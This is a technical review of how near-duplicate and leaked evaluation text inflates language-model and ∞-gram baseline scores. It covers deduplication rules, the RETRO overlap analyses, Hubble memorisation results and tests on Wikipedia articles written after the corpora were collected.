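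Two texts counted as near-duplicates if they differed by edits to less than a fifth of their tokens. Later figures from Shilov and colleagues give a ρ of about 0.45 for a copy with a fifth of its tokens replaced, so most of the matches that Lee and colleagues found were probably close enough to help a neural model. Lee and colleagues warned that such overlap leads researchers to overestimate accuracy and prefer models and settings that overfit their training data.

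They kept the validation copies, deleted the matching text from the training data, and trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the result. These models produced memorised text about ten times less often. Their perplexity was no worse than that of models trained on the original data, and in some cases up to 10% lower. Developers of several later corpora adopted the rule of deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues found that this rule misses many altered copies. After they applied it to the common SlimPajama sequences, about 2,500 versions of each sequence remained that differed from it by no more than 20 edits.

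Near-duplicates can also hide the effect of removing a copy. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 models from GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of the pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, each with an original and four versions in which one token of the answer was different. For each pair, the researchers compared the average loss of the models trained on it with that of the models that were not.

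Training on a unique record lowered its loss by 1.41 on average. For records with near-duplicates, the drop was only 0.50, because about two of the four other versions were usually in the training data anyway. Yet the models reproduced answers from these records much more closely, scoring 0.36 on BLEU (a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1), compared with 0.07 for unique records. A researcher who deletes one exact copy, retrains and sees little change could therefore underestimate leakage if near-duplicates remain in the training data.

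Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that near-duplicates are "functionally members" of the training data "because the model has seen the content". In their definition, the researcher first picks a sequence length, a distance measure and a tolerance ε. A sequence counts as a member if the training data contain any sequence of that length within distance ε of it. At ε = 0, only exact copies count.

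This makes it harder to call a text unseen. An evaluation document that the developers held out of training does not count as a non-member if an edited version remained in the training data. The definition does not set how much the edited version can differ, but the values of ρ offer some guidance. A limit of 20 replaced tokens in 100 would cover copies with roughly half or more of an exact copy's effect. It would leave out weaker copies, whose effects could still add up if there were many.

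The slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) approach the same problem from the model's output and criticise definitions of training-set membership based on n-gram overlap. A model may complete a passage word for word even if those definitions don't count it as training text. Some researchers have inferred from results like this that verbatim output is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that it is good evidence if the model gives the passage a higher probability than comparable unseen text.

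One test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model was given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and continued them with its most likely tokens. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data, and did so about 24% as often for similar passages from after its training data ended. So around a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having seen it.

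The same comparison can show whether a neural model's score on a flagged evaluation passage is suspicious. The researcher scores N comparable passages that have no near-duplicates in training and calculates:

p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 comparison passages scores as high as the flagged passage, p is 2/100. If the flagged passage were also unseen and the two kinds of text were comparable, a value that low would come up at most 2% of the time. A high value does not show that the passage was unseen, because the model may have learned from it without giving it an unusually high score. According to the Hubble results, this is what normally happens after one copy.

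### Which model the copies favour

Researchers can clean the lookup corpus, the neural training data, both, or neither, so there are four possible comparisons. Cleaned data contains no exact copies or near-duplicates of the evaluation text.

| | Neural training data cleaned | Neural training data not cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup corpus cleaned | Favours neither. The scores show how well each model predicts new text. | Favours the neural model. Its lead may be too large, and the gain from adding the n-gram model is probably too small. |
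| Lookup corpus not cleaned | Favours the n-gram model. The scores overstate what counting can predict, but a lead for the neural model is good evidence. | Usually favours the n-gram model. The scores are not valid for new text, but can show what counting the same training text would predict. |

When the copies are left in both places, a single copy lets the ∞-gram model predict nearly every token of a passage, while a neural model may learn almost nothing from it. The two models gain a similar advantage only when there are many copies, or when the copies have so many edits that the ∞-gram model can't match them to the test text. The comparison is still the right one for testing whether the neural model did more than count its own training text.

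The study by Liu and colleagues falls in the top row because they removed suspected copies from the lookup corpus. GPT-Neo and GPT-J belong in the right-hand column because their developers trained them on the original Pile. The Pile's compilers had deleted exact matches with the held-out documents, but many validation documents still shared long runs of text with the training set.

For these two models, the copies probably made the published perplexity gains too small. Suppose the ∞-gram model's sparse estimates are right 75% of the time, and the neural model gives the predicted token a probability of 0.3. Interpolating with the best weight lowers perplexity on those tokens by 35%. If the neural model has learned from copies and gives the token a probability of 0.6 instead, interpolation lowers it by only 5%.

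The actual bias is likely much smaller than in this example. Most prose in the validation set probably had few copies in the Pile, and GPT-J is close in size to the larger Hubble model, which gained little from one to four copies of a book passage. Widely copied code and legal text are more of a concern. The bias doesn't affect the 47% agreement between the ∞-gram model and human-written text, because that score doesn't involve a neural model.

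Llama-2 cannot be placed in either column because its developers did not disclose its training data. Copies in that data would make the ∞-gram model's contribution look too small, while copies the filter missed in the lookup corpus would make it look too large. The fall in perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20 does not show which effect was stronger.

### Retraining, dropping items or using open data

The most direct remedy is to retrain the neural model without the copies, but this also takes by far the most computation. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model the size of GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, one pass through the Pile's 334 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 27,000 hours on an A100 processor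 that sustains 125 trillion operations a second. Wei and colleagues used 200,000 A100 hours for the whole Hubble project, which includes about 20 models.

A smaller model would cost less to train but could understate the effect of the copies, since small models memorise less. The results would also apply only to the retrained model, which may differ from the published one in other ways. Training a second model with the same settings on the uncleaned corpus doubles the cost, but any difference between these two models is then due to the removed text or to chance.

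Deleting all the duplicates in the corpus would confuse the result, because repeated training text can itself raise a model's loss. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data in which 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents, then scored them on held-out text. Loss rose most at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for the largest model. Across the sets of runs, the worst case raised loss by 1.0% to 4.2% compared with training on no repeats. In its worst case, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation.

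So a model retrained on a fully deduplicated corpus may improve on clean text but lose its advantage on leaked text, and a single average score would mix the two effects. It is better to remove only the copies of the evaluation text and replace them with the same amount of other text. Any copies the filter misses will still bias the result, and eight missed copies with 5% of their tokens replaced would have about the same effect as six exact ones.

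Scoring both models only on unleaked items takes far fewer resources. The researcher drops any evaluation item that appears, exactly or as a near-duplicate, in either the lookup corpus or the neural training data. Hubble provides some evidence that this works. Models trained on part of a test set mostly did no better on the questions they had not seen, apart from small improvements on PopQA (factual questions) and, in some settings, on HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a passage). They did worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to. Leakage therefore mainly affects the items that leaked, though Hubble tested this on benchmark questions and not on long documents.

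Dropping a quarter of the documents at random would widen the margin of error by only about 15%. The remaining bias comes from the changed mix of text, as it does whenever test items are dropped. The researcher can correct for it by scoring each kind of text separately and combining the scores in the original proportions. This does not help if nearly all the documents of one kind have leaked, or if those that remain are unusual for their kind.

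Neither the search nor a matched retraining run is possible when the developers have not disclosed the training data. Testing the model is a poor substitute because it usually misses passages with few copies. Making a finished model forget the copies doesn't work well either. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, and all three also damaged its performance on similar text it was supposed to keep.

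The third remedy is to choose a neural model with open training data, such as OLMo 2 or Hubble. The researcher avoids the cost of training but has to index the corpus. At seven bytes per token, an index of Hubble's 500 billion tokens would take about 3.5 terabytes. The researcher can use the index to find the leaked items, but still has to drop them to remove their effect. The findings may not carry over to larger commercial models. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble corpus.

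Hubble is useful for studying leakage itself because all four comparisons in the table can be made without new training. The neural model can be the one trained with the inserted passages or the one trained without them. The lookup corpus can be the base corpus alone, or the base corpus plus a second index of the 80 million inserted tokens, which would take only about 0.6 gigabytes. Because Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random, a researcher could plot both models' scores against that number and see at how many copies the neural model matches the ∞-gram model.

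## Measuring leftover leakage by scoring text according to overlap

Copies of test text that a filter misses can still raise the baseline's score, and the number of documents removed doesn't show by how much. One way to estimate the effect is to measure how much of each piece of test text recurs in the lookup corpus, then compare the scores of pieces with more and less overlap. The method comes from work on RETRO, a neural language model that looks up passages in a large database as it predicts text.

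### What RETRO gained from missed copies

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a language model that processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, the model searches its database for chunks with similar embeddings. It then predicts the next chunk using each retrieved chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. If the database contains a copy of the evaluation text, the search will probably return the chunk the model has just finished, along with the text it is about to predict.

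To guard against this, the researchers removed every training document with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to a validation or test document, and deleted the WikiText-103 validation and test articles from their Wikipedia data. They then trained a transformer language model on the WikiText-103 training set, added retrieval to it, and scored it with several databases. One was MassiveText, their own collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code.

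| Database | Tokens | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (transformer without retrieval) | – | 21.53 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.46 |
| MassiveText, 1% | 18 billion | 18.92 |
| MassiveText, 10% | 179 billion | 13.54 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 12.87 |
| MassiveText, all | 1.8 trillion | 3.21 |

All the rows with a database use the same trained model, so the fall from 18.46 to 3.21 comes entirely from what the model could look up, not from anything it memorised in training. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to overlap that their deduplication missed.

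A rough calculation shows how much copying such a fall would require. Suppose the larger database helped only on copied tokens, and RETRO predicted those perfectly. The copied share would then be:

1 − ln(3.21) / ln(18.46) ≈ 60%

The true share is lower if the larger database also helped with uncopied text, and higher if the copying was imperfect.

One of the WikiText-103 validation articles is about the actor Daniel Radcliffe. C4 held web copies of it, and RETRO could take nearly all of the second and third chunks from them. One copy has "television movie" where the article has "television film", and WikiText-103 replaces some rare words with a placeholder. These small differences, together with other text on the web page, can easily keep a copy below a similarity of 0.8.

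Leakage on this scale can also distort comparisons between models. With the full database, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters reached a perplexity of 3.32 on WikiText-103, compared with 10.65 for an ordinary transformer with 7 billion. If leakage were ignored, retrieval would appear to improve perplexity more than making the model 40 times larger.

### Scoring chunks by their longest shared run

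To find out how much of RETRO's advantage came from leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues scored the evaluation text at different levels of overlap:

1. Cut the evaluation text into chunks of up to 64 tokens.
2. For each chunk, retrieve the 10 most similar passages from the training data, each up to 128 tokens long.
3. Find the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of them, and divide its length by the length of the chunk. The result, r, is 0 if nothing matches and 1 if the whole chunk does.
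4. Choose a limit α, keep only the chunks with r no higher than α, and calculate the model's bits per byte on them.
5. Repeat for other limits and plot the results.

Bits per byte is the total negative log-probability of a text, in base 2, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better. Unlike perplexity per token, it allows comparisons between models with different tokenisers. If a token averages four bytes, a perplexity of 10 corresponds to log₂(10)/4, or 0.83 bits per byte.

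The next table uses invented figures to show how to read the curve. Of 100 chunks of equal length, 60 have an overlap of at most 12.5%, 25 are between 12.5% and 50%, and 15 are above 50%. The ordinary model scores 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 on these groups, and the retrieval model scores 0.76, 0.66 and 0.20.

| Overlap limit α | Chunks kept | Ordinary model | Retrieval model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
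| 12.5% | 60 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 85 | 0.794 | 0.731 | 0.064 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.780 | 0.651 | 0.129 |

At an overlap limit of 100%, the score covers the whole evaluation text. At the lowest limits, it covers only chunks that are new or nearly new, and the retrieval model's advantage is less than a third as large. The slope between the two ends shows how much each model gains from overlap. Because every point includes all the chunks with less overlap, the curve obscures how extreme the group with the most overlap is. In this example, that group contains 15% of the chunks but accounts for 58% of the retrieval model's total advantage. Plotting each group separately would show this more clearly.

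On C4 and WikiText-103, the bits per byte of both RETRO and the ordinary transformer fell as the overlap limit rose, and RETRO's fell more steeply. The ordinary transformer could not retrieve text during scoring, so its improvement must have another cause. It may have memorised some of the leaked text in training. Text that recurs on the web, such as licences, is also often easy to predict, which would produce a slope without any leakage. The difference between the two slopes is therefore better evidence of copying from the database than RETRO's slope alone.

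RETRO also beat the ordinary transformer at the lowest limit, 12.5%, where no chunk shares a run of more than eight tokens with the retrieved passages. Borgeaud and colleagues consider such chunks free of local leakage, and conclude that RETRO can generalise from its database as well as copy from it. Results on Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries that the database does not contain, also support this conclusion. Retrieval lowered the largest model's bits per byte only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50, but the reduction was about the same at every overlap limit.

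On the Pile, the gains were largest for some of the most frequently copied kinds of text. Retrieval cut the largest model's bits per byte from 0.420 to 0.199 on GitHub code and from 0.803 to 0.400 on old books from Project Gutenberg, but only from 1.177 to 1.164 on generated mathematics problems. Borgeaud and colleagues conclude that only a modest fraction of RETRO's overall gains came from leakage, though the rough calculation above suggests that WikiText-103 is an exception.

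The test measures overlap only with the 10 passages that the search returns. If the search misses a copy, the copied chunk counts as new text and makes the low-overlap score look too good.

### Where the gains lie within a chunk

A chunk can pass the eight-token limit and still consist mostly of shared text. Suppose a 64-token chunk matches the retrieved passages in runs of eight tokens, with one different token between runs. The longest run is only 12.5% of the chunk, but 57 of the 64 tokens match.

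Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, therefore sorted single tokens instead of chunks. They trained their own version of RETRO and gave each validation token a number n, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with that token and also appears in the passages retrieved for it. If the passages contain "on the mat" but not "sat on the mat", then "mat" in "sat on the mat" has n = 3. A token that appears nowhere in the passages has n = 0.

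The average loss at n = 5 was 6% of the loss at n = 0. Tokens in long shared runs may be easy for any model, so Norlund and colleagues also compared each token's loss with and without retrieval. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, and almost all of the reduction was on tokens with n ≥ 1. It slightly increased the total loss on tokens with n = 0, and almost never made a prediction worse at n ≥ 3.

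They think this counts against the conclusion that RETRO generalises from its database. In their view, the gains on low-overlap chunks come from copying the short runs those chunks still share with the retrieved text. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* had found a similar dependence on repeated wording in the kNN-LM. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also supports their view. It found that RETRO's gain on a chunk correlates considerably more strongly with the number of single tokens shared with the retrieved text than with the similarity of their embeddings.

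But Norlund and colleagues sorted the tokens in a way that favours their result. A token has an n of 5 only if the retrieved text contains it after the same four tokens, so copying would give the right answer for every token in that group. When RETRO copies the wrong token, the correct one usually goes into a group with less overlap, often n = 0. That would help explain why retrieval seemed harmful at n = 0 and almost never harmful at n = 3 or more.

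The replication was also much smaller than the original. Its database held 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the original size. Its model had 425 million parameters and trained on at most 2.3 billion tokens, compared with 419 billion for RETRO. A model with so little training may learn to copy before it learns to use related text in subtler ways. For the comparison without retrieval, the replication removed the retrieval layers from the same model instead of training one without them. This probably mattered little, because the two kinds of model scored almost the same in the original study.

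Duplicates were also common in the replication's data. Norlund and colleagues excluded passages that came from the document being scored, but describe no filter for copies in other documents. The number of tokens jumps between n = 64 and n = 65 because some retrieved chunks match the previous chunk completely and the text after them matches the current chunk, so the shared run already covers 64 tokens when the current chunk begins. Some of the gain from overlapping tokens must therefore come from outright leakage.

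But most short overlaps are not leakage. "The" appears in almost any retrieved passage, so nearly every "the" in the evaluation text has an n of at least 1. RETRO can also copy useful text from older documents on a related subject. For example, one Wikipedia article about a novel was written after the database was collected, but RETRO predicted the name "Publishers Weekly" in it better because articles on other novels quoted the same magazine. An n-gram baseline is supposed to measure this kind of copying.

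Each group of researchers could be right about part of the gain. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) cautions that overlap probably misses some of what makes a retrieved passage useful, such as similar meaning expressed in different words. An n-gram baseline can only copy, so whether RETRO generalises matters less for it than whether the copied text comes from a leaked version of the evaluation document.

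### Why a rising curve is not enough for an n-gram model

The test is in some ways easier to run on an ∞-gram model, because the suffix array finds the longest match in the whole corpus and can't miss an exact match as an embedding search can. A researcher can plot either the ∞-gram model's agreement or the interpolated model's bits per byte against overlap.

The result is harder to interpret because an n-gram model makes every prediction from overlap. Longer contexts carry more information, so its accuracy should rise with match length even in a corpus with no copies of the test text. Liu and colleagues found such a rise after filtering, but copies the filter missed would produce the same pattern, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the curve alone.

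How researchers group the tokens matters even more here than for RETRO. Suppose the longest match for a context is "sat on the", which occurs once, followed by "rug", while the evaluation text continues with "mat". The model gives "mat" a probability of 0. The method of Norlund and colleagues requires the match to include the token being predicted, so it wouldn't count this failure as a three-token match. The groups with long matches would then contain almost only correct predictions, with or without leakage. Effective n avoids this because it depends only on the tokens before the prediction.

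The number of tokens with very long matches is more informative than the slope. In the 500 later documents that Merrill and colleagues checked against the Pile, the longest match was 66 tokens. If an evaluation set of similar text has many longer matches, some text has been copied, though it could be a licence or a quotation. Finding out what was copied requires checking where the matches come from.

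### Tracing long matches to one document

Liu and colleagues warn that without filtering, the ∞-gram model can very easily "cheat by copying from the very same document". Their index can be used to check for this because it records where each document begins and which source or web address it came from.

Finding only one source for an unbroken match is weak evidence of leakage. As the match grows token by token, the number of documents containing it can fall but never rise, so any long match ends up with one source or a group of identical ones. The place where the match resumes after a break is more informative. If the lookup corpus holds an edited copy of the test text, the match breaks at each edit and then resumes a little further on in the same document.

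The invented example below shows this for a copy with one token replaced every 20 tokens and two extra words after the third run.

| Evaluation tokens | Source of the match | Tokens in the source | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Document A | 501–519 | 500 |
| 21–39 | Document A | 521–539 | 500 |
| 41–59 | Document A | 541–559 | 500 |
| 61–79 | Document A | 563–581 | 502 |

The offset is the position in the source minus the position in the evaluation text. It stays constant when someone replaces words but shifts slightly when someone inserts or deletes them. If unrelated documents happened to share phrases with the evaluation text, the matches would come from different sources or their offsets would vary widely.

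A researcher could run the check as follows:

1. Record the longest match for every context in the evaluation document, with its length and the positions where it occurs. Skip matches that occur more than, say, 100 times.
2. Join consecutive matches into runs, and keep the runs of at least 13 tokens.
3. Group the runs by source document, and keep groups in which the runs appear in the same order with nearly constant offsets.
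4. Calculate the share of the evaluation document that each group covers.

If several edited copies exist, the longest match can switch from one copy to another, and there may be no single document that covers much of the text. Treating near-duplicates as one source solves this problem. It also helps with widely republished news stories, though the limit of 100 occurrences may need to be higher for those.

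The pattern of the runs suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Short runs from many unrelated documents | Ordinary phrases |
| One long run found in thousands of documents | A licence or other boilerplate |
| One long run from a few documents, with no match on either side | A quotation, in one direction or the other |
| Several long runs from one document, in order | A copy or another version of the evaluation document |

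The last pattern can also arise from a shared template, as in the Wikipedia articles on French communes, so someone should read a sample of the matches. Unlike the Big Friendly Filter, the check measures coverage of the evaluation document rather than the corpus document, so it can find a 300-token passage inside a 10,000-token page. It will miss copies with an edit every 13 tokens or fewer unless the researcher also accepts shorter runs.

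To measure how much the suspected copy contributes, the researcher subtracts the counts of the source document, or of its whole group of near-duplicates, and scores the evaluation document again. Agreement is likely to fall somewhat even on clean text, because the removed document is the one that matched best. Repeating the procedure on newly written text shows how large that fall normally is. If agreement drops from 74% to 47% on the suspected document, and from 47% to 45% on new text, about 25 of the 27 points come from the copy. The average of this difference over all the evaluation documents estimates how much the missed copies inflate the baseline's score.

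No published study appears to have run this check on an n-gram model. The argument for it is based on how the model works. An edited copy has to produce a series of matches from one document, in order, and removing that document has to remove the benefit. Testing the check on planted copies would show how reliably it finds them.

The Enron Emails, a part of the Pile containing messages from an energy company, would be a good place to try this scoring. Liu and colleagues report their largest gain on this text. When they combined the ∞-gram model with SILO, a neural model trained only on permissively licensed text, test perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85. SILO had seen little text of this kind, which would explain much of the gain. But email replies often include the message they answer, and a reply with enough new text would pass the 80% filter. If most of the matches come from other emails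 in the same thread, the gain is weak evidence of how well counting predicts new emails.

### Tightening the filter and shrinking the corpus

A second check is to filter the corpus several times, more strictly each time, and see how the score changes. Liu and colleagues used only the 80% threshold. The table estimates how useful a missed copy can be at that threshold and at stricter ones. It assumes that whole documents are copied, that edits are evenly spaced, and that each edit is followed by an eight-token recovery with 47% agreement, as in the earlier examples.

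| Overlap that triggers removal | Edit spacing of the closest copy that passes | Agreement on that copy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of 13-grams | Just under 65 tokens | 92% |
| 50% | Just under 26 tokens | 80% |
| 20% | About 16 tokens | 68% |
| Any shared 13-gram | 13 tokens | 60% |

Even the strictest rule can miss a copy that scores 13 points above the reference level of 47%. A bigger problem is that strict rules also remove ordinary text, so a falling score doesn't prove that the filter is still finding copies. The stage at which the score falls helps to distinguish the removal of copies from the loss of ordinary text. An unrelated document rarely shares half of its 13-grams with the evaluation text unless it is mostly boilerplate, so a clear fall between the 80% and 50% thresholds suggests that the 80% threshold missed copies. A fall that begins only when one shared 13-gram is enough for removal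 could easily come from the loss of legitimate evidence.

A flat curve is reassuring only about copies that the rule can detect. With the threshold lowered from 80% to 50%, the rule would still miss the 300-token passage in a 10,000-token page. The researcher should therefore also tighten a rule that measures the share of each evaluation passage that appears in a corpus document.

In the closest published example, Shao and colleagues found that stricter filtering raised the perplexity of a retrieval-based neural model. They conclude that retrieval helps language modelling mainly through lexical overlap, or shared wording. They also found the 32-token rule critical for removing near-identical documents. But they tried only three settings, too few to show how much overlap separates copies from ordinary shared wording.

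Shrinking the corpus at random gives another clue about leakage and requires no definition of a copy. If a leaked passage has only one copy, a random half of the documents will contain it half the time, so halving the corpus should halve the gain from such passages. Most ordinary phrases will remain because they occur in many documents.

RETRO's results on C4 can be read this way if the smaller databases were random samples. The largest model's gain over the ordinary transformer was 0.12 bits per byte with the full database of 1.75 trillion tokens, 0.07 with 900 billion and 0.04 with 360 billion. If single copies had produced the whole gain, the two smaller databases would have given about 0.06 and 0.02. Single copies may explain a good part of the gain, but the published figures are too coarse for a firm estimate.

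When Liu and colleagues halved their filtered Pile corpus eight times, the gain from the ∞-gram model shrank by roughly the same amount with each halving. If the gain had come from single copies, it would have shrunk most at the first halving. This is modest evidence that single copies did not produce most of the gain. Text with dozens of copies, such as forked code, could still have produced it, because at least one copy would usually survive several halvings.

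## Testing on text written after the corpus was collected

A lookup corpus cannot contain copies of documents written after it was collected, so testing a baseline on newer text can check for leftover leakage without defining what counts as a copy. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the ∞-gram model improved a neural model's perplexity much less than it had on the Pile. Leakage is one of several possible explanations for the difference.

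### What a later date rules out

Time-shifted text is evaluation text written after the lookup corpus was collected. The corpus therefore cannot contain copies of the evaluation document, but it may contain older text that the document's author reused. For example, Wikipedia editors sometimes create an article by moving a section out of an older one, or by pasting in text from a public-domain encyclopedia. An ∞-gram model can complete such passages from the corpus. These matches are fair evidence under the earlier test, based on which text copied the other, although an article that consists mostly of a moved section is hardly new writing.

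The evaluation text has to be newer than every part of the lookup corpus, so a researcher who combines several corpora must go by the latest cutoff. Text that is new enough for one corpus can be too old for a later one. Articles from mid-2023 are new to the Pile and RedPajama, but not to an index that includes web crawls from 2025. Dates on ordinary web pages are unreliable because a site can republish old text under a new date. Wikipedia is a convenient source because it keeps every revision of every article with its date.

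### RETRO's articles from September 2021

Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on 23 hand-picked Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after the researchers collected their training data and database. The subjects include Hurricane Ida, that year's protests in Afghanistan and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. The researchers removed tables, citations and sections such as "References" and "External links", which left mostly running prose.

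The date is a weaker safeguard for heavily edited articles, because the database may hold an earlier version. The set includes articles on the Dutch town of Cuijk and the 2020 Summer Paralympics, both of which almost certainly had Wikipedia pages years before. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore also used their chunk-overlap measure to drop new articles that overlapped strongly with the training data. This overlap came mainly from templates, and little of it remained in the final set.

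This filtering changes what the test measures. Templates are a normal part of new Wikipedia articles, and a model that looks up older articles can predict them legitimately. Without templated articles, the test set probably understates how much retrieval helps on a typical new article. Any remaining gain is also harder to attribute to copying.

RETRO did better than the ordinary transformer on these articles at all four model sizes, from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. Its largest gains were on WikiText-103 and C4, where the database held copies of the evaluation text. WikiText-103 also consists of Wikipedia articles, so comparing it with the newer articles is close to a before-and-after comparison within one domain. Leakage would produce the larger gain on WikiText-103. But the newer set is tiny and excludes heavily templated articles, so the difference in gain could have other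 causes.

### The ∞-gram results on the Pile

Liu and colleagues published their perplexity results in 2024. The formula for their measure of improvement, the share of the gap to a perplexity of 1, is:

gap closed = 1 − (combined perplexity − 1) / (neural perplexity − 1)

For Llama-2 13B on the Pile's test set, adding the ∞-gram model lowered perplexity from 5.43 to 4.42. This is a 19% fall, and it closed 23% of the gap between the original perplexity and 1, the lowest possible value. The difference between the two measures grows as perplexity approaches 1. A 10% fall from 20 closes 10.5% of the gap, while a 10% fall from 2 closes 20%.

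The table gives results for the whole Pile. In each pair of perplexities, the first is for the neural model alone and the second for the combined model.

| Neural model | Lookup corpus | Validation | Gap closed | Test | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | Pile | 22.82 → 13.71 | 42% | 22.86 → 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-2 345M | Pile | 16.45 → 11.22 | 34% | 16.69 → 11.18 | 35% |
| GPT-2 774M | Pile | 15.35 → 10.39 | 35% | 15.40 → 10.33 | 35% |
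| GPT-2 1.6B | Pile | 14.42 → 9.93 | 33% | 14.61 → 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Pile | 13.50 → 10.76 | 22% | 14.08 → 10.79 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pile | 8.29 → 7.31 | 13% | 8.61 → 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pile | 7.46 → 6.69 | 12% | 7.77 → 6.76 | 15% |
| GPT-J 6.7B | Pile | 6.25 → 5.75 | 10% | 6.51 → 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | Pile | 5.69 → 5.05 | 14% | 5.83 → 5.06 | 16% |
| Llama-2 13B | Pile | 5.30 → 4.75 | 13% | 5.43 → 4.76 | 15% |
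| Llama-2 70B | Pile | 4.59 → 4.21 | 11% | 4.65 → 4.20 | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | Pile and RedPajama | 5.69 → 4.66 | 22% | 5.83 → 4.66 | 24% |
| Llama-2 13B | Pile and RedPajama | 5.30 → 4.41 | 21% | 5.43 → 4.42 | 23% |
| Llama-2 70B | Pile and RedPajama | 4.59 → 3.96 | 18% | 4.65 → 3.95 | 19% |

The GPT models share one tokeniser and the Llama-2 models another, so their perplexities are comparable only within each group. Larger models in a family generally gain less from the ∞-gram model. GPT-2 1.6B gained about twice as much as GPT-Neo 1.3B, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-Neo's developers trained it on the Pile. The ∞-gram model seems to help most when the neural model was trained on little similar text.

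### The results on new Wikipedia articles

To answer doubts about their filtering, Liu and colleagues also scored Llama-2 13B, with the Pile and RedPajama as the lookup corpus, on Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after the cutoff of both corpora. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama-2's pretraining data, so that data did not include the articles either.

They combined the models in two ways, with simple interpolation and with the random forest that sets a separate weight for each token.

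| Articles from 2023 | Simple interpolation | Gap closed | Random forest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.64 → 5.48 | 3% | 5.86 → 4.89 | 20% |
| May | 5.43 → 5.27 | 4% | 6.01 → 5.70 | 6% |
| June | 5.49 → 5.21 | 6% | 5.69 → 4.87 | 17% |
| July | 4.93 → 4.93 | 0% | 4.91 → 4.78 | 3% |
| August | 4.64 → 4.46 | 5% | 4.81 → 4.50 | 8% |

On the new articles, simple interpolation closed an average of about 4% of the gap, compared with 21% and 23% on the Pile's validation and test sets. The random forest closed an average of 11%. Llama-2's own perplexity on the new articles was close to its perplexity on the Pile, so the measure itself did not cause the drop.

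The neural model's perplexity should be the same in both settings, since the choice of weights doesn't affect Llama-2's own predictions. But it differs in every month, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why. They must have scored different text in the two settings or given the model different amounts of context. Most likely, they set aside some of each month's articles to train the random forest, so the forest's results cover only the rest. The neural perplexity is higher in the forest setting in four months and slightly lower in July, which fits a change of sample. Shorter contexts would normally have raised it in every month.

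The perplexities in the two settings are therefore not directly comparable. In May, the combined model with the random forest had a perplexity of 5.70, worse than the 5.43 of Llama-2 alone in the other setting. Each percentage is still meaningful because it uses its own baseline, but some of the forest's apparent advantage could come from the choice of articles. Liu and colleagues give no article counts or margins of error, so the change from 20% in April to 3% in July may be mostly noise.

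### Why the gain was smaller on the new articles

**Leftover leakage.** A rough calculation shows how much leakage would explain the whole drop. On the Pile's test set, the ∞-gram model lowered Llama-2 13B's average negative log-probability by ln(5.43/4.42), or 0.206 per token. With simple interpolation on the new articles, the average reduction was about 0.03. Suppose that clean Pile text would also have gained 0.03, and that the combined model predicted every copied token perfectly. The average loss before interpolation was ln(5.43), or 1.692, so the copied share would be:

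(0.206 − 0.03) / (1.692 − 0.03) ≈ 11%

That is a lot of text for a filter to miss, but it probably missed some. If the Pile's compilers held out 0.2% of its Wikipedia documents, the validation and test sets contain about 34,000 of them. RedPajama should include later revisions of most of these articles, yet the filter removed only 21,973 Wikipedia documents from it. Editors will have deleted or merged some articles, but thousands of revised copies may have remained in RedPajama. Wikipedia is only a small part of the Pile, so these copies alone could not account for the drop.

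The Pile includes code, emails and legal text, which repeat a lot of wording. It also includes kinds of text that Llama-2 may rarely have seen in training, whereas Wikipedia was part of the training data for the first LLaMA model. Both differences would make the ∞-gram model more useful on the Pile as a whole than on Wikipedia.

The results for SILO, the neural model trained on permissively licensed text, give some idea of the size of this effect. With the version trained on the broadest data, the ∞-gram model closed 66% of the gap on the Pile's Enron emails, 32% on grant abstracts and 24% on Wikipedia. Even the Wikipedia gain was far larger than the 0 to 6% for new articles. SILO has only 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models usually gain less. For example, the gain was 16% for GPT-Neo 1.3B and 12% for GPT-J. The SILO test also used only the Pile for its counts, and adding RedPajama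 would probably have increased the gain. The choice of domain therefore probably explains only some of the drop.

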